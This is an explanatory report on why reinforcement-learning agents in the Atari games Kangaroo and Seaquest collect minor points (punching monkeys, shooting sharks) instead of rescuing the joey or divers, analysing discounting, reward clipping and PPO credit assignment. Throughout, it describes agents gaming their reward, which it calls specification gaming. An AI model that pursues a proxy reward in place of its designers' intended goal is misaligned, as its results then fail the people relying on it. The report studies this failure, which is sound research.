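# Why neural agents in sparse-reward Atari games collect minor rewards instead of completing the goal

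## The games, their scores and their goals

*Kangaroo* and *Seaquest* are games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. Researchers use them to test reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, here the game's points. In *Kangaroo*, the player is a mother kangaroo climbing towards her captive child, the joey. In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine, picks up divers and brings them to the surface. Agents that consist only of a neural network and learn only from screen images and points often fail to reach the joey or bring the divers to the surface.

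Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) report in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* that an agent trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method, stays in a corner of the screen in *Kangaroo*, punching monkeys and never climbing towards the joey. In *Seaquest*, it keeps shooting while its oxygen runs out. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) had already reported the *Seaquest* behaviour in *BlendRL*, where PPO agents shot sharks for points and never refilled their oxygen. Both papers come from one research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as do most of the experiments on this behaviour, so the two reports are not really independent.

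### Kangaroo

The player has a joystick with eight directions and one button. The *Kangaroo* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software agents use to play these games, lists 18 possible actions for a learning agent: do nothing, press the button, push in one of the eight directions, or push and press together. The player presses the button to punch, pushes sideways to walk, and pushes up to climb a ladder or jump.

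The first screen has four floors joined by ladders. The kangaroo starts at the bottom and the joey waits at the top. To reach the joey, she walks to the ladder on her current floor, climbs it, and walks to the next one. Monkeys come at her to punch her, and they throw objects along the ground or at head height. Other objects drop from the top of the screen. The game's manual calls these objects apples, and the Darmstadt researchers call them coconuts. The kangaroo has three lives and loses one each time she is hit.

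The game's Dutch manual, available as Atari Museum's *Atari 2600 Kangaroo Handleiding* (2020), gives these values:

| Event in *Kangaroo* | Points | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Punching a monkey | 200 | Monkeys keep coming |
| Punching a thrown apple | 100 | As long as monkeys throw |
| Punching a falling apple | 200 | Apples keep falling |
| Picking fruit | 100 (strawberry), 200 (tomato), 300 (cherries), 800 (pineapple) | Three pieces at first; ringing a bell replaces picked fruit with better fruit, at most three times per screen |
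| Reaching the joey | Whatever remains on a counter that starts at 2,000 | Once per screen |

The game gives no points for climbing a ladder or reaching a higher floor. An agent that gets three quarters of the way and is then killed by a coconut earns points only for any fruit it collected and anything it punched.

Rescuing the joey also earns less than the 2,000 points on the counter, because the counter runs down while the kangaroo climbs. According to Atari Compendium, a fan reference on Atari games, the highest bonus a player can collect is 1,500 points on each of the first two screens and 1,600 on the third. Punching eight monkeys earns 1,600 points, which is more than a perfect rescue earns on the first screen, and a slow rescue earns even less. However, the counter also gives the player a reason to finish the rescue, because a player who lets it reach zero loses a life.

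In *Submission #4232*, the speed-runner yep2yel (2014) finished the game in 73 seconds with inputs worked out frame by frame. If that run covers all three screens, it spends a little over 24 seconds on each. A punch scores immediately, while the climb to a rescue takes even the best possible player some twenty seconds or more, and an agent early in training plays far less well.

### Seaquest

The player steers the submarine in all directions and fires torpedoes with the button. Divers and enemies appear in four horizontal lanes. The enemies are sharks and submarines that cross the screen from both sides, and the enemy submarines shoot. The player collects divers by touching them and can carry six at a time. Oxygen drains constantly, and the submarine must surface to refill it.

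A player can surface with some divers aboard, but surfacing with none is an error. In *BlendRL*, Shindo and colleagues describe the penalty as a negative reward, but under the game's rules the player loses a submarine and the score doesn't change. The agent therefore loses the chance to earn more points, not points it already has.

According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, a shark or enemy submarine in Seaquest is worth 20 points at first, and a rescued diver is worth 50. The game adds a bonus for the oxygen left when the player surfaces. Each time the player surfaces with all six divers, the value of an enemy rises by 10 points, up to 90, and the value of a diver rises by 50, up to 1,000.

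The first full load of divers earns 300 points plus the oxygen bonus, about as much as shooting fifteen sharks. The second earns 600 points, as much as twenty sharks at their new value of 30. At the upper limits, six divers earn 6,000 points and a shark earns 90, so one delivery is worth more than sixty sharks. Rescue therefore becomes more valuable relative to shooting as the player completes more deliveries. An agent that never completes the first delivery encounters only the starting values, at which shooting is still a reasonable way to score.

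### What "sparse reward" means here

A sparse reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions. The way research papers apply the term to these two games can confuse a newcomer. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) refers to "sparse-reward settings" when discussing *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*. Ye and colleagues use the opposite term when they write that *Kangaroo* and a third game, *Donkey Kong*, mislead agents with "early, dense rewards".

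Points are plentiful in Kangaroo and Seaquest, but the reward for completing the goal is sparse. An agent that presses buttons at random will soon hit a monkey in Kangaroo or a shark in Seaquest and score points. To earn the goal's reward even once in Kangaroo, the agent has to climb three ladders without dying. In Seaquest, it has to find six divers and bring them to the surface before the air runs out. In this report, "sparse" always refers to the goal's reward.

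An untrained agent wanders without any reward signal in a game that gives no points before the goal. In *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*, it starts earning points for fighting almost at once.

### How an agent learns from points

At each step, the agent observes a *state*, here the recent images on the screen. It chooses an *action*, one of the joystick moves, and receives a *reward*. Its *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. In a purely neural agent, the policy is a network that takes in pixels and outputs a probability for each action.

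Training adjusts the policy so as to increase the expected *discounted return*

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ decisions from now and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Both the *GRAIL* experiments and those of Ye and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$, so each further decision of delay takes one per cent off a reward's weight. The figure that papers report as "episodic return" is a different quantity. It is the plain sum of the points in one episode, with no discount, and this report calls it the score.

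Training relies mainly on two more quantities. The *value* $V(s)$ is the discounted return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its current policy. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ in that state and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior in that state.

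The agent does not know any of these numbers and has to estimate them. In PPO a second output of the network, the critic, predicts $V$. After each decision the algorithm compares the prediction with what followed:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the critic predicts 5 for both the current screen and the next, and the action between them earns a reward of 1. Then $\delta_t = 1 + 0.99 \cdot 5 - 5 = 0.95$, so the outcome was better than the critic predicted. Without the reward, $\delta_t$ would be $-0.05$. PPO estimates an action's advantage by summing $\delta$ over that step and later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step. *GRAIL* (Shindo et al.) uses $\lambda = 0.95$, so the factor is about 0.94.

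PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, in small steps. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the algorithm maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and the clip function holds the ratio within a narrow band. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value in both papers, an action that had probability 0.50 brings no further gain once it passes 0.55 in that round. The *GRAIL* agents play 128 decisions in each of 32 parallel copies of the game, go over those 4,096 decisions ten times, and then collect fresh ones with the changed policy. PPO is for this reason an *on-policy* method: it learns from what the current policy has just done. What the policy no longer tries,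 it no longer learns about.

The older Deep Q-Network (DQN) has no separate policy. A network estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a fraction of random moves for exploration. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the best Q-value in the next state. DQN stores past experience in a buffer and reuses it, so the network can keep learning from a lucky event long after the agent has stopped producing it. Despite these differences, Ye and colleagues found DQN agents stuck at the bottom of *Kangaroo* as well.

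### The Arcade Learning Environment and its modifications

Nearly all research on Atari agents uses the Arcade Learning Environment, software that connects learning programs to an emulator of the Atari console. It can supply the 210 by 160 pixel colour image a human would see or the 128 bytes of the console's memory. As is usual for neural agents, Ye and colleagues shrink the image to 84 by 84 pixels, convert it to greyscale, and give the network the last four images together so that it can detect movement.

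An agent normally chooses an action once every several frames, and in the current version of the platform the emulator holds each action for four. The console draws about 59.92 frames a second, so the agent makes roughly 15 decisions a second. At that rate, the 73-second speed run of *Kangaroo* would take nearly 1,100 decisions, or about 365 per screen if it covers three. This conversion matters for distant rewards because discounting applies to each decision rather than each second.

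Papers do not always state the frame skip clearly. In *GRAIL*, Shindo and colleagues report "updates every 4 steps" for one stage of training and "a step size of 1" for a later one. If these phrases refer to the frame skip, agents in the later stage made 60 decisions a second, and reaching a goal required four times as many decisions as in the earlier stage.

The platform also adds some randomness. Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorise one successful sequence of button presses and ignore the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced "sticky actions" to address this. The emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose, with a probability of 25 per cent in the current version. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues trained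 their agents under these settings for 200 million frames, or nearly 39 days of continuous play. A lack of practice in the ordinary sense therefore does not obviously explain what neural agents do.

Two further tools come from the Darmstadt group, and most of the later experiments depend on them. OCAtari reads the console's memory and produces a list of objects, such as the player, ladders, monkeys, divers and the oxygen bar, with their positions. Logic rules need such a list, because a rule like "go right if the player is left of a ladder" can't be applied directly to a grid of pixels. Agents that combine a neural network with rules of this kind are *neuro-symbolic*. Comparisons between them and purely neural agents are uneven, because the neuro-symbolic agent usually receives the object list and rules for using it, while the neural agent receives only the picture.

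HackAtari changes the games. Their source code is proprietary, so Delfosse and colleagues alter each game while it runs by overwriting particular memory cells. Their collection had more than 224 variations in May 2025. One removes the monkeys and coconuts from *Kangaroo*, so the kangaroo can walk to the joey without being attacked. Ye and colleagues used other variations to train separate skills. These remove the enemies from *Seaquest*, stop the oxygen from falling, or start the kangaroo at a random position.

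Researchers can modify Atari games, so it is essential to check which version of a game a result comes from. *GRAIL* says that purely neural agents drift towards "locally rewarding but ultimately ineffective behaviors", such as firing repeatedly at enemies for minor points. This summarizes the phenomenon well, but it appears in the description of a first training stage that had no enemies and rewarded agents only for reaching the goal. Agents could not have earned points by firing at enemies in that stage, so the remark must be about the ordinary games, and the results printed beside it are not evidence for it.

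### Who decides what the goal is

The agent receives a number for rescuing the joey and a number for punching a monkey, and nothing in the reward identifies the rescue as the goal. That idea comes from the story the game's designers told in the manual and on the screen, and from researchers who adopted that story.

The designers' story is itself not quite unanimous. "The object of the game is to score as many points as you can", begins the description on the Farama Foundation's page for *Kangaroo*, and only then does the rescue come in. For *Seaquest* the corresponding page states that "score points are your only reward". A player who took these sentences literally might well stay with the monkeys. Most people would not, because they recognise a captive child at the top of a set of ladders as something to climb towards. The agent has no such background. When Ye and colleagues call its policy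 "misaligned", they are measuring it against a purpose that they and other human players bring to the game. That is a perfectly reasonable standard, but it is not one the agent was ever given. (Researchers use the term *specification gaming* for behaviour that satisfies a stated objective without achieving what its designer intended.)

The two games also differ in how badly the agent does when judged by score alone. In *Kangaroo*, a PPO agent can get a high score from the bottom floor. In *Seaquest*, an agent that lets its oxygen run out loses the submarine and the points it could have gone on to earn by shooting, which is a mistake even if rescuing divers isn't treated as the goal.

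Researchers also have to turn each game's story into a measurable goal, and they choose different measures. *GRAIL* counts a goal in *Kangaroo* when the agent reaches the child on the top platform, and in *Seaquest* when it collects all six divers and surfaces with them. Ye and colleagues instead record which floor of *Kangaroo* the agent reaches. An agent that dies on the third floor has made progress by their measure but scores zero by *GRAIL*'s. A *Seaquest* agent that repeatedly surfaces before its air runs out, but with only five divers, also scores zero by *GRAIL*'s measure.

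## How discounting and reward clipping change what the agent should prefer

Researchers judge an agent by its score, but PPO and DQN maximise the discounted return. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, calls the reported score "a different objective" from the one most agents optimise. He also points out that the best policy depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, so running the same algorithm with two values of $\gamma$ means optimising for two different policies, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. Castro allows that the mismatch between training and evaluation may be useful as a kind of test, but he wants papers to state the $\gamma$ used in each. For Atari scores, the evaluation $\gamma$ is 1.

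Many training programs also use *reward clipping*, which replaces each reward with its sign, so a 100-point strawberry and a 1,500-point rescue both count as 1. Discounting and clipping can each make a distant goal worth less than nearby punches, even for an agent that could always reach the goal.

### The break-even distance

Suppose an agent can stay where it is and collect a minor reward $r$ every $k$ decisions, without end. The first reward arrives after $k$ decisions, the second after $2k$, and so on, so the discounted return from staying is

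$$V = r\gamma^{k} + r\gamma^{2k} + r\gamma^{3k} + \dots = \frac{r\,\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma^{k}}.$$

The agent could instead go to a goal that is worth $R$ and lies $T$ decisions away. Assume that it earns nothing on the way and returns to the minor reward afterwards. On arrival it receives $R$ and has $V$ still to come, and from the starting point all of this is worth $\gamma^{T}(R+V)$. The goal is the better choice only if

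$$\gamma^{T}(R+V) > V, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad T < T^{*} = \frac{\ln(1+R/V)}{-\ln\gamma}.$$

$T^{*}$ is the break-even distance. It stays the same if the agent never goes back to punching and instead completes a new goal every $T$ decisions. That plan is worth $R\gamma^{T}/(1-\gamma^{T})$, which exceeds $V$ exactly when $T < T^{*}$.

This distance can be short. For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent lands a punch every 20 decisions, or about every 1.3 seconds, staying is worth about 4.5 punches. With $r = 200$ and $R = 1{,}000$, $V$ is about 898 and $T^{*}$ is about 74 decisions, or five seconds.

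If that goal is 90 decisions away, an agent that goes there gives up four or five punches, worth 900 points on average, and gains 1,000, so going raises its score. But its discounted return is about 768 if it goes and 898 if it stays, so training favours staying.

Clipping shortens the distance further. With $r = R = 1$, the term $1 + R/V$ equals $\gamma^{-k}$ and $T^{*}$ equals $k$, here 20 decisions, so the goal is worth seeking only if it is no further away than the next punch. If the goal instead counts 20 times as much as a punch, as in the full-game training of *GRAIL*, $T^{*}$ rises to about 169 decisions, or 11 seconds.

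### What a larger discount factor can do

An obvious remedy is to raise $\gamma$ so that distant rewards keep more of their weight. This table gives the break-even distance in decisions, still with a punch every 20 decisions:

| Discount factor | Goal worth 1 punch (clipped) | Goal worth 5 punches | Goal worth 20 punches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 74 | 169 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 96 | 339 |
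| Limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 | 20 | 100 | 400 |

An agent that barely discounts should prefer the option with more points per decision, which is $R/T$ for the goal and $r/k$ for punching. So it should prefer the goal only when $T < kR/r$, and no discount factor can raise that limit. Under clipping, both rewards have the same size, so the agent should always prefer the nearer one, and a larger $\gamma$ doesn't help a goal that rewards the agent only once.

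A larger $\gamma$ also makes the choice harder to learn. When the goal worth five punches is 50 decisions away, going is worth 28 per cent more than staying if $\gamma$ is 0.99, but only about 5 per cent more if $\gamma$ is 0.999, because both plans then include a long stream of later punches. The agent's estimates must therefore be much more precise to identify the better plan.

Like $\gamma$, the number of decisions per second affects how heavily the agent discounts a delayed reward. At 15 decisions a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward loses half its weight in 4.6 seconds. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) describes Atari experiments in which the agent chose an action every 16 frames, four times the usual interval. With the same $\gamma$, a reward there would take more than 18 seconds to lose half its weight.

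The later stage of *GRAIL* may have the opposite effect. If its "step size of 1" means one decision per frame, a punch every 1.3 seconds becomes a punch every 80 decisions. The break-even distance for a 20-to-1 goal is then about 323 decisions, which last 5.4 seconds instead of 11.

### Kangaroo with its own point values

In *Kangaroo*, a monkey is worth 200 points and the best possible rescue on the first screen is worth 1,500. If the speed run described earlier covers all three screens, even a nearly perfect climb takes about 365 decisions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that far away is discounted to about 2.6 per cent of its value, so the 1,500 points are worth about 38 at the start of the climb.

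Solving the break-even condition for $k$, the number of decisions between landed punches, gives about 180, or 12 seconds of play. With unclipped rewards, an agent that can punch a monkey at least that often gets a higher discounted return by staying where it is than by making a perfect rescue. Without discounting, it would have to punch one at least every 3.2 seconds for staying to be the better choice.

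The PPO agent of Ye and colleagues provides a rough estimate of the actual rate. It averaged 14,592 points per episode in *Kangaroo* and never left the bottom floor. The bonus counter loses about 500 of its 2,000 points during the best climb, so it should run out after roughly a minute and a half. An agent that never climbs would use up its three lives in about five minutes if it died only when the counter ran out. To earn 14,592 points in that time, it would need the equivalent of a 200-point punch every four seconds, or every 60 decisions.

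At that rate, $T^{*}$ for a 1,500-point rescue is:

- about 197 decisions (13 seconds) with $\gamma = 0.99$ and unclipped rewards,
- about 381 decisions (25 seconds) with $\gamma = 0.999$ and unclipped rewards,
- 450 decisions (30 seconds) with no discounting and unclipped rewards,
- 60 decisions (4 seconds) with clipped rewards, whatever the discount factor.

The best climb takes 365 decisions. On these figures, the usual discount factor alone makes staying in the corner preferable, and clipping makes it preferable by a wide margin. An agent that maximised the score would do slightly better by climbing if it climbed almost perfectly. These estimates depend on several guesses and apply only to this agent. The PPO agent that Shindo and colleagues trained for *BlendRL* scored only 790 in *Kangaroo*, less than the points for four monkeys, so it would have much less to lose by climbing.

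### Seaquest with its own point values

In *Seaquest*, the agent earns 300 points plus an oxygen bonus for its first full load of six divers, and 20 points for a shark. If we ignore the oxygen bonus and again assume that the agent hits something every 20 decisions, the break-even distance at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 146 decisions. The agent would therefore have to collect six divers and surface within ten seconds, which is probably too little time. At the upper limits of 6,000 points for six divers and 90 for a shark, the break-even distance is about 275 decisions, or 18 seconds. Without discounting, it would be 300 decisions at the starting values and more than 1,300 at the upper limits.

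Discounting removes much of the extra incentive from the rising value of divers, and clipping removes all of it because a diver worth 1,000 points counts the same as one worth 50.

If the console adds the points for the six divers one after another, the agent receives six clipped rewards of 1 for a delivery instead of just one. The break-even distance at $\gamma = 0.99$ would then be about 84 decisions, which is still less than six seconds. The same would apply in *Kangaroo* if the game added the rescue bonus in instalments.

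Discounting cannot explain why a *Seaquest* agent lets its oxygen run out when the surface is close. Suppose the submarine has a diver aboard and just enough air to reach the surface, and that losing the submarine ends the episode. By surfacing, the agent gives up the few sharks it could shoot before the air runs out, but it can keep shooting sharks afterwards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, surfacing is better as long as the trip takes less than about 69 decisions, or 4.6 seconds, even if the agent gets no points for the diver. Clipping doesn't affect this comparison, because the rewards for both choices come from sharks. An agent that suffocates within that distance of the surface is therefore failing at its own objective, and the cause must lie in how it learned.

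### Deaths, time limits and rewards on the way

The formula assumes that the agent survives the trip, has unlimited time and earns nothing before it arrives. Assuming survival favours the goal. If the agent survives the trip with probability $p$ and death is worth zero, the condition becomes $p\,\gamma^{T}(R+V) > V$, and the break-even distance shrinks by $\ln(1/p)/(-\ln\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 50% chance of dying shortens that distance by 69 decisions, which would reduce $T^{*}$ in the first example above from 74 decisions to 5.

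Whether a death is worth zero depends on the software. Castro notes that some libraries end the training episode whenever the player loses a life, while others continue until the game is over. If losing a life ends the episode, the agent learns as if nothing came after the death, even though the kangaroo has lives left. Castro found that this choice can have a large effect on an agent's measured performance. If monkeys and falling coconuts also kill the agent while it stays in the corner, the true correction is smaller than 69 decisions.

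The time limit should give the agent a reason to send the kangaroo up the ladders, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it has little effect. An event a minute and a half away is more than 1,400 decisions away, so discounting reduces its weight to less than a millionth. The last chance to start a perfect climb and still succeed comes about 24 seconds before the deadline. Even then, losing all reward after the deadline would lower the value of staying by only 2.6 per cent. The loss of a life lowers that value substantially only when too little time remains to reach the joey.

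Minor rewards collected during the climb make the rescue more worthwhile. If the kangaroo could punch monkeys as often while climbing as while standing in the corner, rescuing the joey would add reward without any loss, however far away the joey was. The agent's preference should therefore depend on how much minor reward it gives up by climbing. The first screen also has fruit, and under clipping each piece counts as much as the joey. An agent that collected three pieces and then reached the joey would receive four rewards in 365 decisions, while one that punched a monkey every 60 decisions would receive six. Each monkey punched during the climb would narrow that gap.

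### Why researchers clip rewards

Reward clipping began with the first DQN agents. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applies the same method to seven games, including *Seaquest*, whose scores differ enormously in scale. In a game that awards 200 points at a time, the network's prediction errors and the resulting adjustments are 200 times as large as in a game that awards one. A learning rate that suits one game would be far too large or too small for another.

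The researchers therefore set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and evaluated the agents on the unmodified games. This limited the size of the errors and let them use one learning rate for all seven games. They warned that clipping could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer distinguish rewards of different sizes. Castro describes the same problem by saying that clipping makes the reward partly unobservable, since two quite different situations in the game can produce the same signal.

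Clipping does little harm in many games. Counting rewards is a good substitute for adding up points if all rewards are of similar size, or if the large ones come from doing more of what brings the small ones. Clipping works badly in *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest* because the designers showed the goal's importance by the size of its reward, which clipping discards.

### Alternatives to clipping

Researchers have since found ways to limit the errors without discarding the size of the reward. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one of these, which it credits to Pohlen and colleagues, and applies it to A3C, an older method that, like PPO, trains a policy together with a critic. The agent learns from the raw rewards, but its network predicts a compressed version of the return. The compression function is

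$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z,$$

where the small term $\varepsilon z$ keeps the inverse function well behaved. Apart from that term, a return of 200 becomes about 13 and a return of 1,000 about 31, so the network works with much smaller numbers.

To compute a training target, the algorithm uses the inverse of $h$ to convert the network's prediction for the next state back to ordinary points, discounts it, adds the raw reward and compresses the sum with $h$. Since $h$ always increases with $z$, the plan with the larger return also has the larger compressed return. When outcomes are certain, the break-even distance is therefore the same as for unclipped rewards, which is 74 decisions in the first example instead of 20. Chance complicates this somewhat, because the average of compressed returns is not the compressed average, and the square root makes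 a rare large reward count for less.

Castro cites work from 2019 that changes the discounting by training one agent with several discount factors at once. Value rescaling and larger discount factors complement each other in these games because, as the table above shows, a larger $\gamma$ extends the break-even distance with raw rewards but not with clipped rewards.

Clipping is still common. The Atari agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* learned from rewards of −1, 0 and +1, but the paper reports their scores in raw points. The documentation for CleanRL, a popular open-source reinforcement-learning library, lists reward clipping among the nine Atari-specific details of its PPO implementation.

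### Whether the Kangaroo and Seaquest agents learned from clipped rewards

Neither Darmstadt paper mentions reward clipping or switching it off. For *BlendRL*, Shindo and colleagues took their purely neural PPO agent from CleanRL and linked to the program whose documentation lists reward clipping. Ye and colleagues used CleanRL's versions of PPO, DQN and C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns. The "clipping coefficient" in the papers' lists of settings is PPO's $\epsilon$, which is unrelated to rewards. The PPO agents in both papers most likely learned from clipped rewards, but this is an inference from the library's default, and either group could have changed the code.

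Shindo and colleagues report in *GRAIL* that the agent in the full game received a reward of 20 for completing a level and 1 for every other rewarded event. Like clipping, this scheme makes all minor rewards equal, but it gives a larger reward for completing a level. The paper does not make clear whether the purely neural PPO agent in the comparison learned from the same reward.

The neuro-symbolic agent in *BlendRL* may have had a similar reward. One comparison in that paper reports an average return of 186 for it in *Kangaroo*, while the main results report 12,619 points. The game's manual lists no punch or fruit worth less than 100 points, so 12,619 points correspond to at most about 126 scoring events, too few to produce a return of 186 if each counted as 1. A reward of 20 for each rescue and 1 for each smaller scoring event could produce it, for example with eight rescues and 26 smaller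 events. The two figures may come from separate training runs, so this is only a hint.

If the hint is right, comparing the two kinds of agent does not isolate the effect of the logic rules. With a minor reward every 60 decisions and $\gamma = 0.99$, a clipped reward makes the joey worth seeking from at most 60 decisions away, and a 20-to-1 reward from about 285. The *BlendRL* version of *Kangaroo* also placed the kangaroo at random positions, so in some episodes she would have started well within 285 decisions of the joey. A neuro-symbolic agent with the 20-to-1 reward would then have had a reason to climb, apart from its logic rules, that a neural agent with the clipped reward lacked.

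## How training settles on the nearest reward

Discounting and clipping cannot explain why a *Seaquest* agent runs out of air close to the surface, so the way the agent learns must be part of the explanation. PPO learns only from experience that its current policy has just collected. Early in training, this experience contains many small rewards and almost no completed goals. As the agent learns to collect the small rewards, it completes the goal even less often.

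### From random play to a habit

An untrained network starts at roughly the level of random play, which Shindo and colleagues list in *BlendRL* as 215.5 points in *Seaquest*, the value of about eleven sharks, and 100 points in *Kangaroo*, half the value of punching one monkey. Ye and colleagues ran 128 copies of the game in parallel and collected 128 decisions from each before every update, so their first batch held 16,384 decisions, or about 18 minutes of play. In *Kangaroo*, that batch probably contained a few punches and no rescue.

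Suppose the critic initially predicts 0 everywhere, and a punch earns a clipped reward of 1. The punch has $\delta = 1$, and the actions just before it receive advantages of about 0.94, 0.88, 0.83 and so on, whether or not they helped.

The critic also learns to predict a reward when a monkey is near. Suppose it predicts 0.80 for standing beside a monkey and 0.75 for standing one step further away. A step towards the monkey now gives $\delta = 0.99 \cdot 0.80 - 0.75 = 0.042$, and a step away gives $\delta = 0.99 \cdot 0.75 - 0.80 = -0.0575$. Neither step earns a reward, but training already favours staying near monkeys. If the ladder lies in the other direction, training discourages the first step towards it.

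Positive advantages make punching more likely. With 18 possible actions, a random policy presses the punch button without moving the joystick about 6 per cent of the time. If every round of training multiplied that probability by 1.1, the point at which PPO's clipping removes the incentive for a larger increase, it would pass 50 per cent after 24 rounds. Real training is less regular, but the 40 million decisions in Ye and colleagues' experiments allow about 2,440 rounds, so this habit could form in the first hundredth of training.

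The next batch of experience comes from the changed policy. To reach a ladder and climb it, the agent has to choose the same direction many times in a row. If training has halved the probability of that direction at each decision, the chance of choosing it ten times in a row falls to about a thousandth of what it was. The agent therefore reaches ladders less often, and the critic and the policy get fewer chances to learn about them. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that an agent's actions determine its training data, so an agent that always pursues the reward it knows may never find a better strategy.

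To keep the policy from settling too early, PPO adds a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Both Darmstadt papers give this bonus a weight of 0.01. The bonus keeps individual actions varied, but random steps left and right soon cancel out, so the kangaroo ends up roughly where she began. Conti and colleagues call such exploration undirected, or "dithering".

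The remaining chance of success can be very small. If a full climb happened by accident once in ten million decisions, a run of 40 million decisions would contain about four climbs. PPO would train on each one for one round of updates and then discard it.

### How far back a reward reaches

Even when the agent reaches the goal, PPO gives little direct credit to the early actions that led there. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, each additional decision before a reward multiplies that reward's weight in the advantage estimate by $\gamma\lambda = 0.9405$. The table compares this weight with the weight from discounting alone.

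| Decisions until the reward | Time | Weight from discounting alone | Weight in the advantage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 seconds | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 1.3 seconds | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 3.3 seconds | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 6.7 seconds | 0.37 | 0.002 |

Without reward clipping, a rescue worth 1,500 points that is 100 decisions away adds only about 3 points to the advantage estimate, while a monkey worth 200 points that is five decisions away adds about 147. Discounting alone would leave the rescue worth about 549 points, so $\lambda$ shrinks its value by a much larger factor than discounting does.

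The rest of the credit has to pass through the critic. After a first rescue, the critic raises its predictions mainly for the last second or two before the joey. If the agent returns to those screens, the higher predictions produce a positive $\delta$ there, and the critic can raise its predictions for slightly earlier screens. Once the critic has learned the whole route, a single step towards the ladder produces a positive $\delta$ immediately, and the small weights in the table no longer matter. But this requires the agent to keep returning to the upper floors, and its new habit keeps it away from them.

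The length of each recording is another limit. Both Darmstadt papers list 128 decisions per copy of the game for each round, or about eight and a half seconds of play. If a perfect climb takes about 365 decisions, as the speed run suggests, it spans at least three rounds. PPO has finished learning from the first round's actions by the time a rescue happens in the third, so the rescue adds nothing directly to their advantages, and information about it can pass back only through the critic.

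DQN can learn repeatedly from a lucky rescue stored in its replay buffer. But in its basic form, each update carries information about the reward back by only one decision, so DQN needs many updates to connect the first ladder with rescuing the joey. If the agent has never rescued the joey, the buffer contains no rescue to learn from.

*BlendRL*'s version of *Kangaroo* had random starting positions and no falling coconuts. If the purely neural PPO agent trained in this version and the positions included the upper floors, it should sometimes have started close to the joey. Its low score suggests that this did not help much, so the rarity of the goal seems a less complete explanation.

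### Why a better action can lose ground

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse a simpler relative of PPO. Their agent keeps a separate adjustable number $\theta(s,a)$ for every action in every state and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. Training changes each number in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a),$$

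where $d(s)$ is the share of its (discounted) time that the agent spends in state $s$.

Because the formula multiplies the three terms, a large advantage has little effect if the agent rarely visits the state or rarely tries the action. If the agent spends 1 per cent of its time at a ladder and climbs 2 per cent of the time it is there, with an advantage of 10, the product is 0.002. If it spends half its time in the corner and punches half the time it is there, with an advantage of only 0.1, the product is 0.025. Training then strengthens punching more than ten times as fast as climbing.

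Mei and colleagues also give an example with a single state and three actions, which have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They compare two starting policies that both choose the worst action 94 per cent of the time. The good start gives the best action a probability of 5 per cent and the second-best 1 per cent. In the bad start, these two probabilities are swapped. Training quickly reaches the best action from the good start, but takes a very different path from the bad one.

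The two better actions compete for probability. Suppose training has reached probabilities of 2, 60 and 38 per cent for the three actions, from best to worst. The average reward is then about 0.60. The best action's reward is much higher, but the agent tries it so rarely that its number rises by only 0.008 for every 0.181 that the second-best action's number gains. After the softmax turns the numbers back into probabilities, the best action is slightly *less* likely than before. In *Kangaroo*, punching could make climbing less likely in the same way, while both replace aimless wandering.

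In this theory the agent does recover. Mei and colleagues prove that, after $t$ updates in the single-state case, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. Making $c$ ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times larger, but the shortfall still shrinks towards zero. With an entropy bonus, training converges exponentially fast, but to the policy that maximises reward and entropy combined.

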